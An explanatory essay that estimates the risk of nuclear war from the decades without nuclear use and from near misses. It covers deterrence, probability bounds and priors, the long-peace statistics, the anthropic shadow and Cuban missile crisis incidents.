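# Estimating the risk of nuclear war from near misses and decades without use

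## Why the absence of nuclear war since 1945 is disputed evidence

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, although nine states now have them. Anyone estimating the risk of nuclear war therefore has to work from eighty-one years without one and a number of occasions when one may have been close. People who know both sets of facts well draw opposite conclusions from them.

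Two former US secretaries of defense disagreed about keeping nuclear weapons indefinitely. James Schlesinger, who served under Presidents Nixon and Ford, said in a 2009 interview that the country would need a strong nuclear deterrent for decades at least, and probably "more or less in perpetuity". In the same interview, excerpted in RealClearWorld's *Why We Don't Want a Nuclear-Free World*, he attributed the hope of abolishing the weapons to American utopianism and parochialism. Robert McNamara, secretary for seven years under Kennedy and Johnson, concludes in Errol Morris' 2003 documentary *The Fog of War* that "the indefinite combination of human fallibility and nuclear weapons will destroy nations". He credits luck with preventing war in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, though luck was only part of his explanation. In an interview that the National Security Archive holds, he also called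 it the best-managed crisis of the postwar period.

Strictly, Schlesinger and McNamara were answering different questions. Schlesinger was talking about what the United States needs, and a person can think nuclear weapons indispensable and still find them very dangerous. Martin Hellman, an emeritus professor of electrical engineering at Stanford, nevertheless takes Schlesinger to have found the risk acceptable and McNamara to have found it unacceptable in *Comments on NRC Study Mandated by Section 1674 of the FY2020 NDAA* (2020). Schlesinger never gave a number, so this is an inference, but it is a reasonable one because keeping nuclear weapons in perpetuity means accepting their risk indefinitely.

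### Deterrence and the ways it can fail

Deterrence means preventing an attack by convincing the other side that attacking would leave it worse off than holding back. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) points out that an adversary also weighs what will happen if it does nothing. Deterrence can therefore fail even when the weapons work and the adversary fully believes the threat of retaliation, because a government that expects restraint to ruin it may attack anyway.

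Nuclear deterrence depends on being able to retaliate after an attack. A first strike tries to cripple the enemy's nuclear forces before they can fire, and a second strike is the retaliation by whatever is left. If enough weapons would survive to devastate the attacker, neither side gains by shooting first. McNamara, who later became pessimistic about this system, had helped design it. As secretary of defense, he announced the doctrine of "assured destruction", which required the United States to keep enough weapons to devastate an attacker even after a first strike.

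Deterrence also needs some danger to work. The economist Thomas Schelling compared it to standing near a cliff. Nobody can credibly threaten to jump, but a person can credibly move closer to the edge, where a slip is more likely. *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* (Scouras 2019) argues that deterrence depends on the fear that any nuclear use might escalate to a holocaust, so smaller arsenals might make war more likely, even though they would make the worst war less terrible.

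A nuclear war could start by several routes. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, separate them by what the leaders know and order:

- In a deliberate attack, a government chooses to strike on accurate information about the situation.
- In an accidental or unauthorized launch, safeguards fail and a weapon flies or explodes without an order from the leadership.
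- In an inadvertent nuclear war, a state wrongly believes that it is already under nuclear attack and fires what it takes to be a counterattack.

The trigger for an inadvertent war could be quite ordinary. Barrett's *False Alarms, True Dangers?* mentions a training exercise, a weather phenomenon and a malfunction. In this literature, a false alarm is a warning of nuclear attack when no attack is under way. Some writers use "accidental war" for what Barrett calls inadvertent war, which causes confusion. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) counts an accidental explosion as a war only if it leads a state to attack another with nuclear weapons.

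Measures that deter a deliberate nuclear attack can make an accidental one more likely. Washington and Moscow both feared that a first strike would wreck their ability to command their own forces, so both built systems to detect incoming missiles and fire before the warheads landed. This practice, called launch on warning, makes a deliberate surprise attack less attractive but leaves leaders very little time to discover that a warning is false. In *On Assessing the Risk of Nuclear War*, Scouras (2021) judges that the accidents, misunderstandings and false alarms of the Cold War were arguably more likely to lead to nuclear use than any calculation that using the weapons would be advantageous. If that is right, the absence of nuclear war since 1945 is fairly good evidence that leaders do not choose nuclear war, but rather weaker evidence that they cannot start one by mistake.

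### Why a probability needs a period

The probability of nuclear war can only be estimated over a specified period. In an example from Baum and colleagues, the chance of a nuclear war next Wednesday afternoon is tiny compared with the chance of one in the coming decade. Hellman, in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2021), refuses to use the phrase "probability of nuclear war" without specifying a time period. The usual measure is the annual probability, the chance that at least one nuclear war happens in a given year.

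Small annual probabilities add up, and the sum is easy to do. If the annual probability is *p*, the chance of getting through one year without a war is 1 − *p*. The chance of getting through *n* years is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times, and the chance of at least one war is whatever remains:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Take *p* as 1% and *n* as 85 years, Hellman's figure for the life expectancy of a child born today. Then 0.99 to the power of 85 is about 0.43, which leaves a 57% chance that the child lives to see a nuclear war. (Adding up 85 separate single percents would give 85%, which is too high, because it counts more than once the histories in which several wars occur.) The same calculation for other values, none of them yet an estimate of the real risk, gives:

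| Annual probability | Over 10 years | Over 85 years | Over 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| 1% | 10% | 57% | 87% |
| 3% | 26% | 92% | over 99% |

Over a lifetime, a 1% annual risk makes nuclear war more likely than not, while a 0.1% annual risk leaves it unlikely. Most people would probably think the difference between these rows is small if they saw only the annual figures.

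Much smaller values are also possible. If deterrence failed at a rate of one in 100 million per year, which Hellman compares with the chance of an extinction-level asteroid impact, the risk over 85 years would be less than one in a million, and Schlesinger's perpetuity would look quite safe. That rate is a million times lower than 1% a year. Because the range is so wide, an estimate accurate to within a factor of ten could be enough to decide both the argument and policy, which is why analysts make estimates that they admit are crude. Hellman notes that a change in nuclear posture that would be dangerous if the annual probability were 0.0001% might be highly desirable if it were 1%.

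The table assumes that the risk is the same every year, but it has varied. Baum and colleagues illustrate the problem with an example from baseball. Cleveland had won two World Series in 114 years, an average of 1.8% a year, yet oddsmakers gave the team a 17% chance for 2018 because it was good that year. Similarly, the risk of nuclear war is higher than average in a year with a severe crisis, meaning a confrontation in which the leaders of nuclear-armed states consider war a real possibility. Hellman accepts that the risk varies but still uses a constant figure, arguing that nobody can say when the next dangerous period will come.

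Assuming a constant annual risk seems fair for a single lifetime but not for perpetuity. Any constant risk above zero, however small, makes the chance of an eventual war approach 100% over time. McNamara's sentence, which depends on the word "indefinite", is then close to a theorem. But if the annual probability started at 1% and halved every ten years, the chance of a war at any time in the future would be only about 18%. The two secretaries could therefore disagree about whether the risk is rising or falling as well as about its size, and arithmetic alone cannot settle which of them was right.

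### Learning from something that has not happened

Statisticians use two terms to describe how much evidence, such as eighty-one years without nuclear war, should change a person's mind. A prior is the probability a person assigns before taking account of the evidence, and a posterior is the probability they assign afterward.

Suppose a buyer thinks there is a 20% chance that a used car has a hidden engine fault. This is the prior. The car then passes a mechanic's test that catches three out of four faulty engines and passes every sound one. Out of 100 such cars, all 80 sound ones would pass, and so would 5 of the 20 faulty ones. The posterior is therefore 5 in 85, or about 6%. If the mechanic had looked only at the paint, every car would have passed and the probability would have stayed at 20%.

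The record without use, meaning the years since August 1945 in which no nuclear weapon was used in war, works like a passed inspection. It ought to lower a person's estimate of the risk. By how much depends on the prior, and on how often a dangerous world would have passed the same inspection. (The record starts after the two bombings for a reason. Baum and colleagues point out that in 1945 only one country had the weapons, and it could use them without fear of nuclear retaliation.)

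A second source of evidence comes from engineering. An accident chain is the sequence of steps that must all occur for a first event to lead to a catastrophe. For example, a pan of oil catches fire on the stove, the flames reach the curtains, nobody is there to put them out, and the house burns down. Suppose a household has a pan fire once every five years, and one such fire in fifty destroys the house. Multiplying the two gives a 0.4% chance per year of losing the house. The family would then have a 92% chance of getting through twenty years with the house intact, so its survival is very weak evidence about the risk. The four pan fires they should expect over the same period would be much stronger evidence.

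Hellman's example is the Concorde, the supersonic airliner, which had no fatal accident until July 2000, when a tire burst on runway debris and ruptured a fuel tank, and the leaking fuel caught fire and brought the plane down. The fleet had made so few flights that this one crash turned the Concorde from the safest airliner in the statistics into the most dangerous, so its clean record had been weak evidence of safety. The first two steps of the accident, tire failure and tank rupture, had already given warning. Concorde tires failed at least thirty times as often as those of a comparable subsonic airliner, and more than one failure in ten punctured a tank. No Concorde had yet gone through the last two steps, but Hellman suggests that engineers could have used data from fuel leaks and fires on other aircraft.

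Hellman concedes that hindsight helps here, and that the method does not suit crises well in some respects. Unlike a cooling pump, which either works or fails, a crisis can be more or less dangerous, and it is often hard to say which of two was more so. Much also depends on how particular people behave under pressure.

*Assessing the Risks of Unintentional Nuclear War*, a 2025 opinion piece in Modern Diplomacy, argues that a scientific probability must rest on how often an event has happened, so a world without nuclear wars offers no basis for calculating the odds of one. This standard is too strict for the whole chain of events leading to nuclear war. It would have ruled out any estimate of the Concorde's crash risk on the day before its crash, even though there was plenty to count. But it is a serious objection to estimating the final step, because no confrontation between nuclear-armed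 states has ever ended in nuclear war and we have no similar planets to supply the missing figure.

### The coin that teeters

To explain what near misses add, Hellman compares each year to a coin toss in which heads means a nuclear war and tails means none. Every toss so far has come up tails, which makes it hard to say how heavily the coin is weighted. But the way it lands is also evidence. If it dropped flat on tails every time, that would be further evidence for Schlesinger. If it sometimes stood on its edge and leaned one way and then the other before falling, that would be evidence for McNamara. A near miss is like a toss that lands on its edge, because it is an event that went partway to catastrophe before stopping.

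The case for reassurance is that the past eighty-one years included reckless leaders, faulty equipment and bitter confrontations, yet none of them led to nuclear war. Deterrence is one explanation. Shultz, Perry and colleagues, a group of former senior US officials, write that mutual assured destruction creates "enormous inhibitions" against using the weapons, though they also call the arrangement precarious. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued that deterrence brings the probability of nuclear war close to zero. On this view, a near miss shows that a safeguard worked, and the analyst Bruno Tertrais has concluded that no incident since the Second World War came close to nuclear war. People often hold the reassuring view without stating it. In *How risky is nuclear optimism?*, Hellman (2011) finds it in society's resistance to even minor changes in nuclear posture.

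Scott Sagan, who debated Waltz in print, argued that accidents, false alarms and inadvertent escalation can defeat deterrence even when no leader wants a war. If some years since 1945 passed without nuclear war only because of luck or one officer's good judgment, survival was less assured than the record suggests. In an article, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US nonprofit, doubts that the diligence and good luck of the Cold War can last indefinitely among nine nuclear states, many of them hostile to one another. The list of known near misses is also probably incomplete. Scouras notes that what may have been the most serious incident became public only in 2002, forty years after it happened.

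Both camps can accept the same list of events and still disagree, because the list omits the most important quantity, the escalation probability. This is the chance that a near miss of a given kind would have ended in nuclear war. Suppose there had been ten near misses. If each had a 1% chance of escalating to nuclear war, the chance that at least one would have done so was about 10%. If each had a 10% chance, the overall chance was about 65%.

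## What eighty-one years without nuclear use can rule out

Even without any information about crises or false alarms, the record of eighty-one years without nuclear use puts an upper limit of about 3.6% on the annual probability of nuclear war. That limit is too high to settle most of the disagreement between Schlesinger and McNamara.

### The highest risk that fits the record

If the annual probability had been 50% since 1945, getting through 81 years without a war would have been like tossing 81 heads in a row, and nobody would put that down to luck. If it had been 0.0001%, a quiet record was almost certain. Statisticians usually draw the line between believable and unbelievable luck at one chance in twenty. The annual probability *u* that sits exactly on this line after *n* years without an event satisfies (1 − *u*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives

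u = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For *n* = 81, *u* is 0.036, or about 3.6% a year. If the annual probability were any higher, the chance of eighty-one years without nuclear use would be less than one in twenty.

Dividing three by the number of years gives nearly the same answer (3/81 is 3.7%). The test therefore rejects any average gap between events shorter than about a third of the record, which for nuclear war is about 27 years. *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas 2024) applies the same cut-off to vacuum decay, a hypothetical physical event that would annihilate every planet nearby. None has happened here in the 13.7 billion years since the big bang, so the test rejects an average gap shorter than about 4.5 billion years.

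The one-in-twenty threshold is a convention. An analyst who rejected only annual risks that gave the record less than a 1% chance would get a ceiling of 5.5%. An annual risk of 0.85% would give the record a 50% chance.

The bound reflects only how surprising the record would be at a given level of risk. The probability of that level of risk also depends on the prior, as it did with the used car, so the bound doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the true risk is below 3.6%.

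The bound is mainly useful for catching estimates that are too high. Barrett and colleagues, for example, use such a bound to check their model of inadvertent war. The bound falls too slowly to be of much use for showing that the risk is low. It would fall to 1% only if there were no nuclear use until about 2243, and to 0.1% only after nearly 3,000 years in all without use.

### Why the same record gives different estimates

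A best guess, unlike a ceiling, requires a prior. The oldest choice is to treat every annual probability from 0% to 100% as equally likely. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out the consequences of this assumption in the eighteenth century and used the result to estimate the probability that the sun will rise tomorrow.

The derivation is short. The chance of *n* quiet years is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and its average over all values of *p* between 0 and 1 is 1/(*n* + 1). So under this prior, 81 quiet years had a chance of 1 in 82, and 82 quiet years have a chance of 1 in 83. Of the histories that get through 81 years, 82 out of 83 also get through the next one, which leaves a 1 in 83 chance of war. In general, the chance of an event in the next year is

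1/(n + 2)

This is Laplace's rule, and here it gives about 1.2%.

But nobody would knowingly choose this prior for nuclear war. It implies that in August 1945 there was an even chance of a nuclear war within the first year, and only a 1% chance that the annual probability was below 1%. Under this prior, reaching 2026 without a nuclear war was very unlikely.

The British statistician Harold Jeffreys proposed a different prior in the twentieth century. An even spread over annual probabilities is not an even spread over, say, the odds of war, so Laplace's answer depends on the scale the analyst happens to use. Jeffreys looked for a prior that gives the same conclusions on any scale. For a yes-or-no event, the Jeffreys prior is proportional to 1/√(*p*(1 − *p*)), which puts extra weight near 0% and near 100%. After *n* quiet years, the chance of an event in the next year is

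0.5/(n + 1)

or about 0.6% for 81 years. The two formulas differ as if Laplace had added two imaginary years to the record, one of them with a war, while Jeffreys had added one imaginary year with half a war in it.

Neither prior puts much probability on very small risks. An analyst who has no idea whether the annual probability is nearer to 1% or to one in a million might instead give equal weight to each factor of ten. If the range runs from certainty down to Hellman's asteroid figure of one in 100 million, the estimate falls to about 0.09%.

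| Calculation | Assumption about the risk before seeing the record | Annual probability after 81 quiet years |
|---|---|---|
| 95% upper bound | None | At most 3.6% |
| Laplace's rule | All values from 0% to 100% equally likely | 1.2% |
| Jeffreys prior | Extra weight near 0% and 100% | 0.6% |
| Equal weight to each factor of ten | Anything down to one in 100 million | 0.09% |

All four calculations use the same 81 years. The bound is higher than the other three results because it answers a different question. Those three answer the same question and differ more than tenfold only because they use different priors.

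Over long periods, these estimates also imply less risk than a known annual risk of the same size, because each further year without nuclear use would lower the estimate for the next. For a child born today who lives 85 years, Laplace's rule gives a 51% chance of seeing a nuclear war, while a constant annual risk of 1.2%, the rule's current estimate, would give 64%.

### Comparing particular levels of risk

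Another way to use the record is to calculate how likely 81 years without nuclear use would be at particular levels of risk. This needs no prior, so it keeps the evidence in the record separate from the analyst's existing beliefs about the risk.

| Annual probability | Chance of 81 quiet years |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0002 |
| 3% | 0.08 |
| 1% | 0.44 |
| 0.1% | 0.92 |
| One in 100 million | Almost 1 |

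The record all but rules out an annual risk of 10%, at which the chance of eighty-one years without nuclear use would be about one in 5,000. It is also quite strong evidence against 3%, even though 3% is below the ceiling, because the record is eleven times as likely at 0.1%. But the record is only about twice as likely at 0.1% as at 1%, and it is almost equally likely at any annual risk between 0.1% and one in 100 million.

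This is a problem because the dispute about keeping nuclear weapons is mostly about the lower rows. Suppose two people consider only annual risks of 1% and 0.1%. The pessimist starts out 80% confident that the risk is 1%, and the optimist 80% confident that it is 0.1%. After accounting for all 81 years without nuclear use, the pessimist is still 66% confident in 1%, and the optimist is 89% confident in 0.1%. Both have moved toward the lower risk, but they still disagree. For the evidence to favor 0.1% over 1% by twenty to one, nuclear weapons would have to go unused until about 2276.

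### Whether every year counts the same

The starting date makes little difference. Starting in 1949, when the first Soviet bomb test ended the American monopoly, leaves 77 years and a ceiling of 3.8%. Starting in 1955, when the Soviet Union first tested a two-stage hydrogen bomb, leaves 71 years and a ceiling of 4.1%. Moving the start from 1945 to 1955 raises the estimate from Laplace's rule only from 1.2% to 1.4%. Counting the bombings of 1945 as an event would matter more, because one year of use in 82 doubles that estimate to 2.4%, but no country could have retaliated with nuclear weapons then.

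The calculations also assume that each year's outcome is independent of earlier years, which is doubtful for conflicts between states. *Testing the Power-Law Hypothesis of the Inter-Conflict Interval* (2023) examines the gaps between successive conflicts of the same two states from 1816 to 2014. If years were independent and the risk were constant, a pair of states would be as likely to fight after fifty years of peace as after one. Under the power law that the paper tests, the risk is highest soon after a conflict and falls as the peace lengthens. The fitted exponent, which determines how quickly long gaps become rare, is between 1.0 and 1.2 in the three eras up to 1946 and about 1.7 in the two since.

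If dangerous years cluster in this way, a record without nuclear use may partly reflect a long period of tolerable relations. It would then be weak evidence about the risk once relations turn bad.

The assumption of constant risk matters most. The record limits the total risk that the world has run since 1945, but that total could have been spread over the years in very different ways. If the risk was a steady 1% a year, the chance of 81 years without nuclear use is 44%. If it was 50% in 1962, the year of the Cuban missile crisis, and 0.1% in every other year, the chance is 46%. The record alone cannot distinguish these two histories, yet the first implies a 1% risk next year and the second implies 0.1%.

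In *How Dangerous?*, the historian Gavin (2020) leans toward something like the second history. Gavin writes that the Cuban crisis was arguably the last real threat of thermonuclear war, and that the danger has "decreased enormously" since the early nuclear age.

The risk could also have risen. *Just Like Yesterday?*, a review essay on four recent books about nuclear strategy, opens with Vladimir Putin's threats during Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine and a Pentagon forecast that China would have about 1,500 warheads by 2035. Anyone who thinks a recent change created a substantially new situation has to discard most of the years without nuclear use. The ceiling is 8.2% a year if only the period since the Soviet Union's collapse in 1991 counts, and 53% if only the four full years since the invasion of Ukraine count, which rules out very little. Discarding the earlier years altogether is surely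 too drastic, since much about deterrence has stayed the same, but nobody knows how much to discount them.

### The long peace and the statistics of war

The great powers have not fought another war on the scale of the two world wars. Historians call this the long peace, and it is one possible sign that the risk of nuclear war is falling. If large wars in general have become less likely, nuclear war may well have too.

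In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019), the computer scientist Aaron Clauset tested whether the postwar lull in wars between states could be due to chance. He used the Correlates of War dataset, which lists 95 such wars that began between 1823 and 2003 and each killed at least 1,000 people in battle. The test builds on a mid-twentieth-century model by the British meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson. In this model, new wars begin at a constant average rate, and their sizes follow a power law, a distribution with many small values and a few enormous ones. The model fitted the data well, except that the power law held only for wars with more than about 7,000 battle deaths.

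Data that follow a power law can easily contain lulls that look like trends. In Clauset's example, if Americans' heights followed a power law with the same average as today, about 180 million people would be 17 centimeters tall and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. If these people stood in line in random order, someone walking past would see many short people between giants and could easily conclude that no giants were left.

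For the test itself, Clauset defined a large war as one in the deadliest quarter of the list, with at least 26,625 battle deaths. The counts do seem to show a change:

| Period | Large wars | Average interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1823–1939 | 19 | 6.2 years |
| 1914–1939 (part of the above) | 10 | 2.7 years |
| 1940–2003 | 5 | 12.8 years |

Clauset then simulated histories in which the risk of large wars stayed constant. Each kept the real starting years of the 95 wars but gave every war a size drawn at random from the list of real sizes. About 62% of these histories contained a stretch of at least 64 years with five or fewer large wars, so the long peace would not be unusual even if the risk had never changed. When Clauset extended the simulation forward, the postwar pattern had to continue for about another hundred years before it became statistically distinguishable from luck. Even if no large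 wars occurred after 2003, that point would come only a few decades sooner.

This test makes it fairly easy to attribute the long peace to chance, because it counts a quiet stretch anywhere in the 181 years, whereas the long peace begins at a date that people had independent reasons to think important. A stricter test would look only at one particular 64-year period. If the 24 large wars had arrived at a constant rate, that period would have had five or fewer about 15% of the time. This is lower than 62%, but still above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

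Failing to detect a change also doesn't show that there was none. Clauset acknowledges that 95 wars give the test little power, and concludes only that any change cannot have been dramatic. The analysis also covers the whole world, so more wars in Africa, the Middle East and Southeast Asia could have offset a real peace among European powers. Clauset did not test the narrower claim that matters most for nuclear risk, which is that states with nuclear weapons avoid large wars with one another.

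Other statisticians do find a change. Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2019), in *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths*, searched two datasets that include civil wars for dates when the pattern of war deaths shifted, without choosing any date in advance. They found shifts around 1910 and 1950, on either side of the world wars, and others in the 1830s and around 1994. The result held for deaths as a share of world population and also for raw deaths, which avoid Clauset's objection that dividing by a fast-growing population nearly always makes violence seem to decline. Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, still call claims of a lasting postwar trend controversial.

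For nuclear risk, the dispute mainly shows how hard it is to draw conclusions from a small number of events. At the 1823 to 1939 rate, we would expect about ten large wars from 1940 to 2003, but there were five. If statisticians cannot agree on whether that shows a change, then with no nuclear wars to count, they have little hope of detecting a trend in them.

### The case for starting with a low estimate

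The calculations so far have assumed that we can learn the rate of nuclear war only by waiting to see whether one happens. Defenders of deterrence can fairly reply that we already know a good deal about the risk, because leaders who face retaliation have every reason to hold back. On this view, a reasonable person in 1945 would not have spread their beliefs about the risk evenly between 0% and 100%.

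Political scientists call the developed form of this argument the theory of the nuclear revolution. It predicts that states with second-strike forces will avoid both nuclear war and major conventional war with one another, because a conventional war might escalate. The prediction came before the record it explains, which supports the theory more than an explanation made afterward would. *Just Like Yesterday?* recounts that the economist Jacob Viner suggested in November 1945 that the prospect of nuclear strikes "may make statesmen and people determined to avoid war", when many others expected nuclear war to come quickly.

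Deterrence cannot explain the whole record, because nuclear states have also refrained from using the weapons against countries that could not retaliate with their own. The United States lost in Vietnam and the Soviet Union withdrew from Afghanistan without using them. A norm against use, often called the nuclear taboo, explains this restraint. If leaders regard the weapons as unusable except perhaps as a last resort, fewer conflicts could lead to their use. With both deterrence and the norm at work, one should expect eighty-one years without nuclear use.

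Suppose someone is 90% confident in the theory and the norm, and puts the annual probability of nuclear use at 0.01% if that explanation is right and 1% if it is wrong. This person's overall estimate is about 0.11% a year before taking into account the 81 years without nuclear use. Those years reduce the chance that the explanation is wrong from 10% to just under 5%, and the overall estimate falls to about 0.06%.

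That is twenty times lower than the result of Laplace's rule, and it seems to me a perfectly respectable position.

 

More than four-fifths of the remaining risk, though, comes from the one-in-twenty chance that the explanation is wrong. This kind of optimist's estimate therefore depends much more on how confident anyone can be that deterrence works than on how safe it is when it does.

There are several reasons to be less confident. The four books reviewed in *Just Like Yesterday?* all argue against the theory of the nuclear revolution. The critics accept that nuclear weapons make major war between nuclear states less likely, but they deny that both sides have always been equally vulnerable. How well each side's weapons could survive a first strike varied during the Cold War, and better sensors and more accurate missiles may be eroding that protection now. Two of the critics, Keir Lieber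 and Daryl Press, add that a small arsenal, such as the Soviet one of the 1950s, discourages an attack in peacetime but becomes a tempting target once a war has begun. If these critics are right, the theory's conditions held for only part of the 81 years, and the record is a weaker test of the theory than it seems.

The theory also depends on the danger that Schelling's cliff illustrates, because leaders who believed escalation was impossible would lose a reason to be cautious. Waltz and Sagan drew opposite conclusions from this combination of danger and restraint.

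Gavin thinks the danger of nuclear war has fallen a great deal and that American policy exaggerates it, but he is skeptical of anyone who claims to know why no such war has happened. "We don't really know why we have never had a thermonuclear war", he writes, and he notes that scholars with millions of pages of documents still disagree about what caused the First World War. He also allows that costly American efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons may have helped to prevent a disaster. If so, the low risk was partly a result of those efforts and might not last without them.

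### The anthropic shadow

Another objection applies to every calculation above. If a nuclear war had killed everyone, nobody would be here to count the years, so perhaps people were bound to find a clean record however dangerous the world was. This would be a selection effect, a distortion that arises because only some histories leave observers. The blog post *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too* rejects a popular version of this argument, which holds that humanity could have destroyed itself in the 1960s in 99% of possible worlds and we would still find ourselves in one of the others.

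The academic version comes from Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*. They list nuclear war among the threats to human existence but deal mainly with natural hazards such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. Let *P* be the probability of a catastrophe in some past period and *Q* the probability that humanity survives it. Among histories that still contain observers, the proportion with a catastrophe in their past is

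PQ/(1 − P + PQ)

Their example sets *P* at 50% and *Q* at 10%. Out of 1,000 Earths, 500 have no supervolcanic eruption. The other 500 have one, and humanity survives on 50 of them. People therefore remain on 550 Earths, of which 50, or 9%, have an eruption in their past. The true probability of 50% is 5.5 times the frequency that survivors would find. This factor grows without limit as *Q* approaches zero, and Ćirković and colleagues conclude that the historical record deserves no confidence as a guide to the probability of events that would certainly extinguish humanity.

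Thomas accepts this arithmetic but thinks it leaves out part of the evidence. Survivors do tend to find fewer eruptions than the true rate would suggest, but their survival is itself evidence that the rate is low, and the two effects cancel exactly.

To see the cancellation, suppose that the probability of an eruption in each period is either 1/2 or 1/11, that humanity has a 10% chance of surviving each eruption, and that people look back over eleven periods and find one eruption. The reasoning about the 5.5 implies that they should suspect the true probability is 1/2.

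- Surviving all eleven periods has a probability of 0.0014 if the figure is 1/2 and 0.39 if it is 1/11. Survival therefore favors 1/11 by about 280 to one.
- Given survival, finding exactly one eruption has a probability of 0.39 if the figure is 1/2 and 0.10 if it is 1/11. This favors 1/2 by about four to one.
- Together, the evidence favors 1/11 by about 72 to one.

Someone who tossed a coin eleven times and saw one head would get the same ratio of 72 to one when comparing those two values for the chance of heads. The tosses don't endanger the person, so the danger nuclear war poses to observers doesn't affect the ratio.

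The same reasoning works if any nuclear war would kill everyone. Suppose 1,000 planets have an annual risk of nuclear war of 0.1% and another 1,000 have an annual risk of 1%. After 81 years, about 922 of the safer planets and 443 of the more dangerous ones still have people on them. As in the shadow argument, all the survivors see no nuclear war in their past, but about two-thirds of the inhabited planets are the safer kind. The ordinary comparison gave the same two-to-one ratio in favor of the lower risk.

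Defenders of the anthropic shadow can answer that people on Earth could never have observed their own extinction, so they learn nothing from having survived. Thomas responds by imagining Jill, a Martian who would have existed whatever happened on Earth. Jill can clearly treat Earth's survival as evidence that eruptions are rare. Jack, who lives on Earth, knows the same facts about its history. The only difference is that he also knows he is Jack. Thomas argues that this extra knowledge has no bearing on how often volcanoes erupt, so Jack should reach the same conclusion as Jill.

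The argument is persuasive, but it relies on a disputed principle. Thomas assumes that people should match their beliefs to known chances as usual, even when the outcome affects how many people will exist, and expects this assumption to be controversial. Some philosophers would apply the rule only to an imaginary person who does not yet know who they are, which can give different answers.

For nuclear war, the disagreement may not matter much, because the shadow effect is large only when a catastrophe leaves almost nobody. If people survived a nuclear war, their descendants would know about it, and we could have been among them. The formula of Ćirković and colleagues can show how quickly the effect shrinks as the share of survivors grows. Here *P* is the chance of at least one nuclear war in 81 years, and *Q* is extended to mean the share of observers who would remain after one. The table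 gives the chance that an observer would find no nuclear war in those 81 years, assuming the shadow argument is right.

| Share of observers remaining after a war | Clean record at 10% a year | At 1% a year | At 0.1% a year | Preference for 0.1% over 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All (no shadow) | 0.0002 | 0.44 | 0.92 | 2.1 to one |
| 90% | 0.0002 | 0.47 | 0.93 | 2.0 to one |
| 50% | 0.0004 | 0.61 | 0.96 | 1.6 to one |
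| 10% | 0.002 | 0.89 | 0.99 | 1.1 to one |
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | None |

If nine in ten people would survive a nuclear war, accepting the shadow argument barely changes what the record can rule out. Even if only one in ten would survive, the record still nearly rules out an annual risk of 10%, though it no longer helps much to distinguish 1% from 0.1%. The choice between Ćirković and Thomas matters only to someone who expects a nuclear war to kill almost everyone. In that case, if the shadow argument is right, 81 years without nuclear use cannot rule out any annual risk below 100%.

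## How close crises between nuclear powers came to war

The decades without nuclear use cannot show whether the risk was steady or concentrated in 1962, so the events of that year have to be examined directly.

The Cuban missile crisis began on October 16, when President Kennedy learned that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. He announced a naval blockade on October 22, and on October 28 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles in return for a US promise not to invade the island. In *Historical Case Study*, Bennett counts twelve incidents in the crisis that could have led to unintended or unauthorized nuclear use. Four paths to nuclear use stand out. Each depended on different people, and what stopped one would not have stopped another.

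### The planned invasion

Kennedy and nearly all his advisers at first wanted to bomb the missile sites in Cuba and then invade. One draft of a televised speech would have announced that the air force had already attacked, "with conventional weapons only". As late as October 27, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed services, recommended air strikes followed by an invasion.

None of these people knew that Soviet forces in Cuba also had battlefield nuclear weapons, short-range arms meant to repel a landing. Soviet warheads reached the island on October 4 and stayed until December 1. US intelligence never detected them there, according to the National Security Archive's *Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60* (2022). The public learned of the battlefield weapons only in 1992. McNamara said afterward that an invasion force "almost surely would have been met by nuclear fire".

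"Almost surely" is probably too strong. Hellman notes that the Soviets apparently kept the warheads separate from their launchers, though within easy reach. On October 27 Moscow also forbade its commander in Cuba to use the warheads without its approval. Nobody knows whether Soviet forces would have obeyed that order once American troops were overrunning their positions.

A delay and then a bargain prevented the invasion. Kennedy persuaded newspapers to hold the story for a week, during which he and some of his advisers came to see how dangerous an attack would be. Khrushchev's concession then removed the main reason for one. Fidel Castro, who knew about the battlefield weapons and thought an invasion was imminent, had urged Khrushchev to strike the United States first, but Khrushchev did not do so.

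The danger continued after October 28. Kennedy demanded the removal of other weapons besides the missiles, and American invasion plans peaked on November 15. Soviet nuclear warheads remained on the island, and Washington still did not know about the battlefield weapons.

### Two lost planes

On October 27 a Soviet missile shot down an American U-2 reconnaissance plane over Cuba and killed its pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson. Four days earlier, Kennedy and his advisers had agreed to attack any missile site that shot down a U-2. An attack would have killed Soviet soldiers, and Hellman suggests Kennedy saw that this would put Khrushchev under the same pressure to escalate that Kennedy himself faced. Kennedy refused to retaliate, which infuriated the military. Washington knew about the loss the same day, but historians could not follow the debate over it closely until they had Kennedy's secret recordings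 of the meetings. Of the four paths to war, this is the clearest case of a leader's deliberate restraint preventing escalation.

The other U-2, flown by Captain Charles Maultsby, was collecting air samples near the North Pole to learn about a Soviet nuclear test. The northern lights made it hard for him to navigate by the stars. *Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis, Williams and colleagues, 2014) describes how an unidentified voice on the radio told him to turn right, which would have taken him deeper into Soviet territory. He challenged the voice with a code and got no answer. When he picked up Russian music on the radio, he realized where he was and headed for Alaska.

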